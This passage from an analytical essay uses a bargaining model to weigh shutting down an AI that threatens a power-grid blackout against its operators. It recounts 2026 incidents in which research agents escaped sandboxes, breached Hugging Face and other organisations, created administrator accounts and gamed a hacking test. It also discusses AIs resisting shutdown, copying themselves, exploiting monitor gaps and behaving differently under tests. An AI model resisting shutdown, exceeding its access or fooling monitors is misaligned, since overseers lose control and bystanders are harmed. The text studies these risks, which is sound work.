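The same doubts make the AI's assurance weak, because leaving it running might not satisfy it or prevent a malfunction. Goldstein thinks such problems make war between AI and humanity fairly likely. He starts from Fearon's bargaining model. In it, as in Kydd and McManus's, some division is usually better for both sides than war. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize and each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects to get 56 percent of the prize by fighting, and no division can give both that much.

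Operators and an AI could easily disagree like this about whether a shutdown would work. Goldstein expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be a real agent and would in effect put their chance of winning at 100 percent. Such people would see nothing to bargain about and would probably shut the AI down, thinking it had malfunctioned.

Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power, so even operators who judged the odds correctly might not trust a bargain with one. More data and computing power improve these systems, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may come to improve themselves. A side that expects to fall behind has reason to attack early, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An off-switch is especially hard to bargain over, since whoever controls it gains power over the other side. If the operators agreed to leave the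 AI running out of their reach, they would lose their means of enforcing the agreement.

This argument fits a growing AI better than one due for retirement. The grid system may well be out of date, and its operators might sensibly comply for a few months while they install manual controls or newer software. But the AI could expect this. Its operators wanted to retire it and can't easily convince it that they have changed their minds, so they have a commitment problem too.

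In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) objects that writers on AI risk have neglected the related possibility that an AI could come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. An AI that thought its operators were only stalling might cut the region's power even after they complied.

In a conflict between states, each side can usually hurt something the other wants to keep, which helps to limit the fighting. Goldstein notes that an AI may have no cities or civilians for people to threaten in return. His proposed remedies include property and contract rights for AI systems, which would let them trade with people and give them more to lose by fighting. These rights might make an AI's promises more believable over the years, but operators facing an immediate threat would not have time to set up the legal system they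 require.

### When disconnecting the AI is the best choice

The model from the game theory section can express these doubts as a rule. As before, the figures are invented. The blackout would do 100 units of harm, complying would do 10, and trying to disconnect the AI would do 5. The chance of a blackout if the operators refuse, p, is 0.4. The two remaining variables are q, the chance of a blackout if they comply, and f, the chance that an attempt to disconnect the AI fails and causes the blackout.

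The average loss is then 40 from refusing, 10 + 100q from complying, and 5 + 100f from disconnecting. Disconnecting is better than complying when f is less than q + 0.05, and better than refusing when f is less than 0.35, so it is the best choice only when f is below both limits.

| How the AI seems to the operators | q | Cost of complying | Disconnect if f is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
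| Extreme on one issue only | 0.02 | 12 | 7% | comply |
| As likely to be faulty as to mean what it says | 0.2 | 30 | 25% | comply |
| Liable to do anything | 0.35 | 45 | 35% | refuse |

The less the operators trust the AI to stop, the more risk of failure they should accept when disconnecting it. If it seems to have a single obsession, a 10 percent chance of failure is too high, and they should leave it running. If it seems liable to do anything, they should disconnect it even at a 30 percent chance of failure. If the chance of failure is above 35 percent, they should still go ahead with the retirement and hope for the best, because obeying would be worse.

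In the middle row, half of the 40 percent comes from a fault that would occur whether or not the operators complied. Fear of such a fault gives them no reason to obey, so the case for disconnecting the AI gets stronger as the fault accounts for more of their fear.

An inscrutable AI probably belongs between the top and bottom rows, because the operators cannot rule out either description. If they think both are equally likely, q is 0.185 and the limit is 23.5 percent, so inscrutability helps the AI much less than a known obsession would.

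The limits also depend on how much people would lose by disconnecting the AI. If they would lose 20, perhaps because hospitals and factories relied on it, the operators should never disconnect the AI with a single obsession. They should disconnect the AI that might do anything only if f was below 20 percent.

### Not knowing whether the shutdown would work

Inscrutability also makes f harder to estimate. The operators may not know whether the AI has copied itself to other machines or hidden a script that would trip the grid.

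Uncertainty about f does not by itself change the best choice, because the expected loss depends only on the average value of f. Suppose the operators think f is equally likely to be 5 or 45 percent. The average is 25 percent, so the expected loss from disconnecting is 30. That is less than the expected loss from refusing or obeying an AI that might do anything, but much more than the expected loss from obeying one with a single obsession.

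The operators could investigate before acting. With the AI that might do anything, they would disconnect it if they found that f was 5 percent, losing 10, and refuse its demand if f was 45 percent, losing 40. Their average loss would be 25, which is 5 less than if they acted without investigating. But the AI could use the delay to protect itself, and if that raised f by 10 percentage points, investigating would no longer reduce the average loss.

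The chance that the threat is real and the chance that a shutdown fails are also likely to rise together. Suppose the danger from refusing comes entirely from a hidden script, which the operators think is 40 percent likely to exist. A sudden disconnection does damage only if the script exists and runs before they can stop it. With the values of q in the table, they should disconnect an AI that might do anything as long as the chance that an existing script runs first is below 87.5 percent. For the AI with a single obsession, the threshold is 17.5 percent. So evidence that makes the threat more believable, such as the discovery of part of a script, can also make a shutdown look riskier.

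Shutting down an AI would be harder and more dangerous once it has spread. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND Corporation paper, Vermeer (2025) examines three responses to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. None is sure to work, and all could seriously harm bystanders, with the pulse alone able to black out far more than one region.

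In the model, disconnecting the AI would then do about as much harm as the threat itself, so shutdown would no longer be the best choice. The case for shutdown therefore holds only while the AI runs on machines that its operators can reach. If they wrongly think it does, they will also underestimate the threat, because an AI with copies elsewhere would lose little in a blackout. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to help protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI and that it would need in order to copy itself.

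Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes situations where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". For the impossible ones, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, which means restricting what an AI could attack. On a power grid, for example, manual controls would reduce the damage from a blackout. With the model's figures, complying with the AI that has a single obsession is better than refusing only if the damage is above about 26, so the operators could refuse if manual controls cut the damage from 100 to 25.

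They would also have to be sure who was threatening them. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior officials advising the US president during a global cyberattack in which AI takes over robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power. According to RAND's report on the exercise, *Infinite Potential*, one of their main needs was to attribute the attack correctly. A message that appears to come from the grid's AI might come from someone who had hacked into it, and disconnecting the AI might then accomplish nothing.

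### What the developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI had its own attribution problem in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own AI agents only on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident.

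The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But they found flaws in a server that supplied them with software, used the server to exchange messages and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for ways to pass the test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, OpenAI took it offline and closed the holes it knew about. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July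 agents had found another way out.

OpenAI acted much faster after a new alert on 19 July. By the end of 20 July it had begun stopping the test everywhere, cut the research machines off from outside networks and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models involved by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it shut down one more version it had overlooked. It moved the weights to restricted storage.

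OpenAI also paused work on models that had not taken part. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's latest models intended for release. The halt was partly due to concern about Astra, a forthcoming model that seemed dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), while still holding back some smaller experiments.

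OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported in late October that OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models and running them internally until 1 October. The models now train offline on stored web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

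During that pause, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic had similar trouble. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations since April during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

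### What the pauses can say about a threat

The pauses show that developers will stop systems they consider dangerous even when stopping is expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

But none of these systems made threats or demands, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to believe them or whether giving in would keep the company safe. It also owned the computers that the models ran on and could turn them off without anyone's permission. When f is close to zero, disconnecting the AI is the best choice in all three rows of the table, so a brave operator and a timid one would both have paused the systems.

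The agents were not especially inscrutable either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes their written reasoning, which shows them looking for ways to pass a test. According to Fortune (2026), Redwood Research, an outside group that studied the incident, saw agents pursuing a score rather than a longer-term scheme. People who understood the agents less well might have stopped them sooner, or might have hesitated for fear of provoking them.

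The July record is better evidence about f. OpenAI's 5 July repair failed within days, partly because the managers in charge did not know the agents had been using the server to coordinate. Nine days after the company began a full response, a version of the research model was still available. An AI that had threatened the grid might need only one such remaining version to carry out its threat.

Later tests also found gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences before restarting training. The models escaped from isolated machines and reached the internet, though OpenAI found no route that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. An earlier review by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood had found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.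 OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a developer with full access to its own machines keeps finding new ways out, a grid operator should not rely heavily on a precise estimate of f.

OpenAI has also tried to make shutdowns faster. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

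A threat would have little effect on such a procedure. An AI gains by threatening only if someone can hear the demand and call off the shutdown. An automatic shutdown leaves no one in that role, much as an automated launcher leaves a leader no chance to back down. An AI that knew this would have less reason to make threats. But if it had already set up an automatic response of its own, the shutdown would trigger the blackout before anyone could intervene.

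Competition could also make developers more reluctant to switch a system off. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. A pause sets a company back further when its rivals keep working. Both companies still paused later that year, so they could evidently tolerate the setback, at least for a few weeks. A grid operator probably has fewer rivals, but its customers may object to a shutdown sooner.

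### How an AI differs from a human leader

Developers can test an AI repeatedly to see how often it attacks, which nobody could do with Khrushchev over Berlin. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems exposed as bait. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, went for the bait in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Both ran without their usual safeguards.

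Operators could use similar tests to estimate p and q. They could run copies of the grid's AI in a simulated control room, refuse some and obey others, and count the blackouts in each group. Chamberlain had no comparable way to test what Hitler would do after Munich. The AI might then turn out to be fairly predictable even if nobody understood its reasoning.

The figures would be only as reliable as the simulation. Fortune reported that Anthropic found one of its models, Mythos 5, kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. An AI that causes blackouts in a test because it thinks nothing is real might behave well on a real grid. It is also possible that an AI behaves well only because it suspects a test, and would cause blackouts on a real grid. Also, OpenAI itself compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, shortly before releasing Astra.

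Copies of an AI may also behave differently from one another. One research model drove most of the Hugging Face attack, but not every agent that came across the shared messages joined in. Some judged the activity unethical and left. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". A test might therefore show that 5 percent of copies would carry out a threat without showing whether the copy now in charge of the grid was one of them.

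Developers can also retrain an AI, which no government can do with a foreign leader. Because they can switch it off, change it and restart it, a shutdown need not be final, which should make people more willing to order one on slight evidence. It is less clear whether this would reassure the AI, since a system that cared about its present goals might object to retraining almost as much as to retirement if the retrained version might no longer pursue them.

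A human leader also carries a reputation from one crisis to the next, and McManus found that a strong reputation for madness brought leaders more attacks. An AI's reputation may not carry over to its next version. On 19 July another unreleased model gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it came from the same family as GPT-6.1 Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Astra did very well in OpenAI's tests, yet within weeks the company had reportedly shelved it for straying outside its authorised scope.

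Operators threatened by a new version would therefore have learned less than they might think from years of working with the old one. If they trusted it because its predecessor had behaved well, they might wait too long to disconnect it. The public might make the opposite mistake by treating every AI as one character. After one AI carried out a threat, people would then be quicker to shut down systems that had never threatened anyone.
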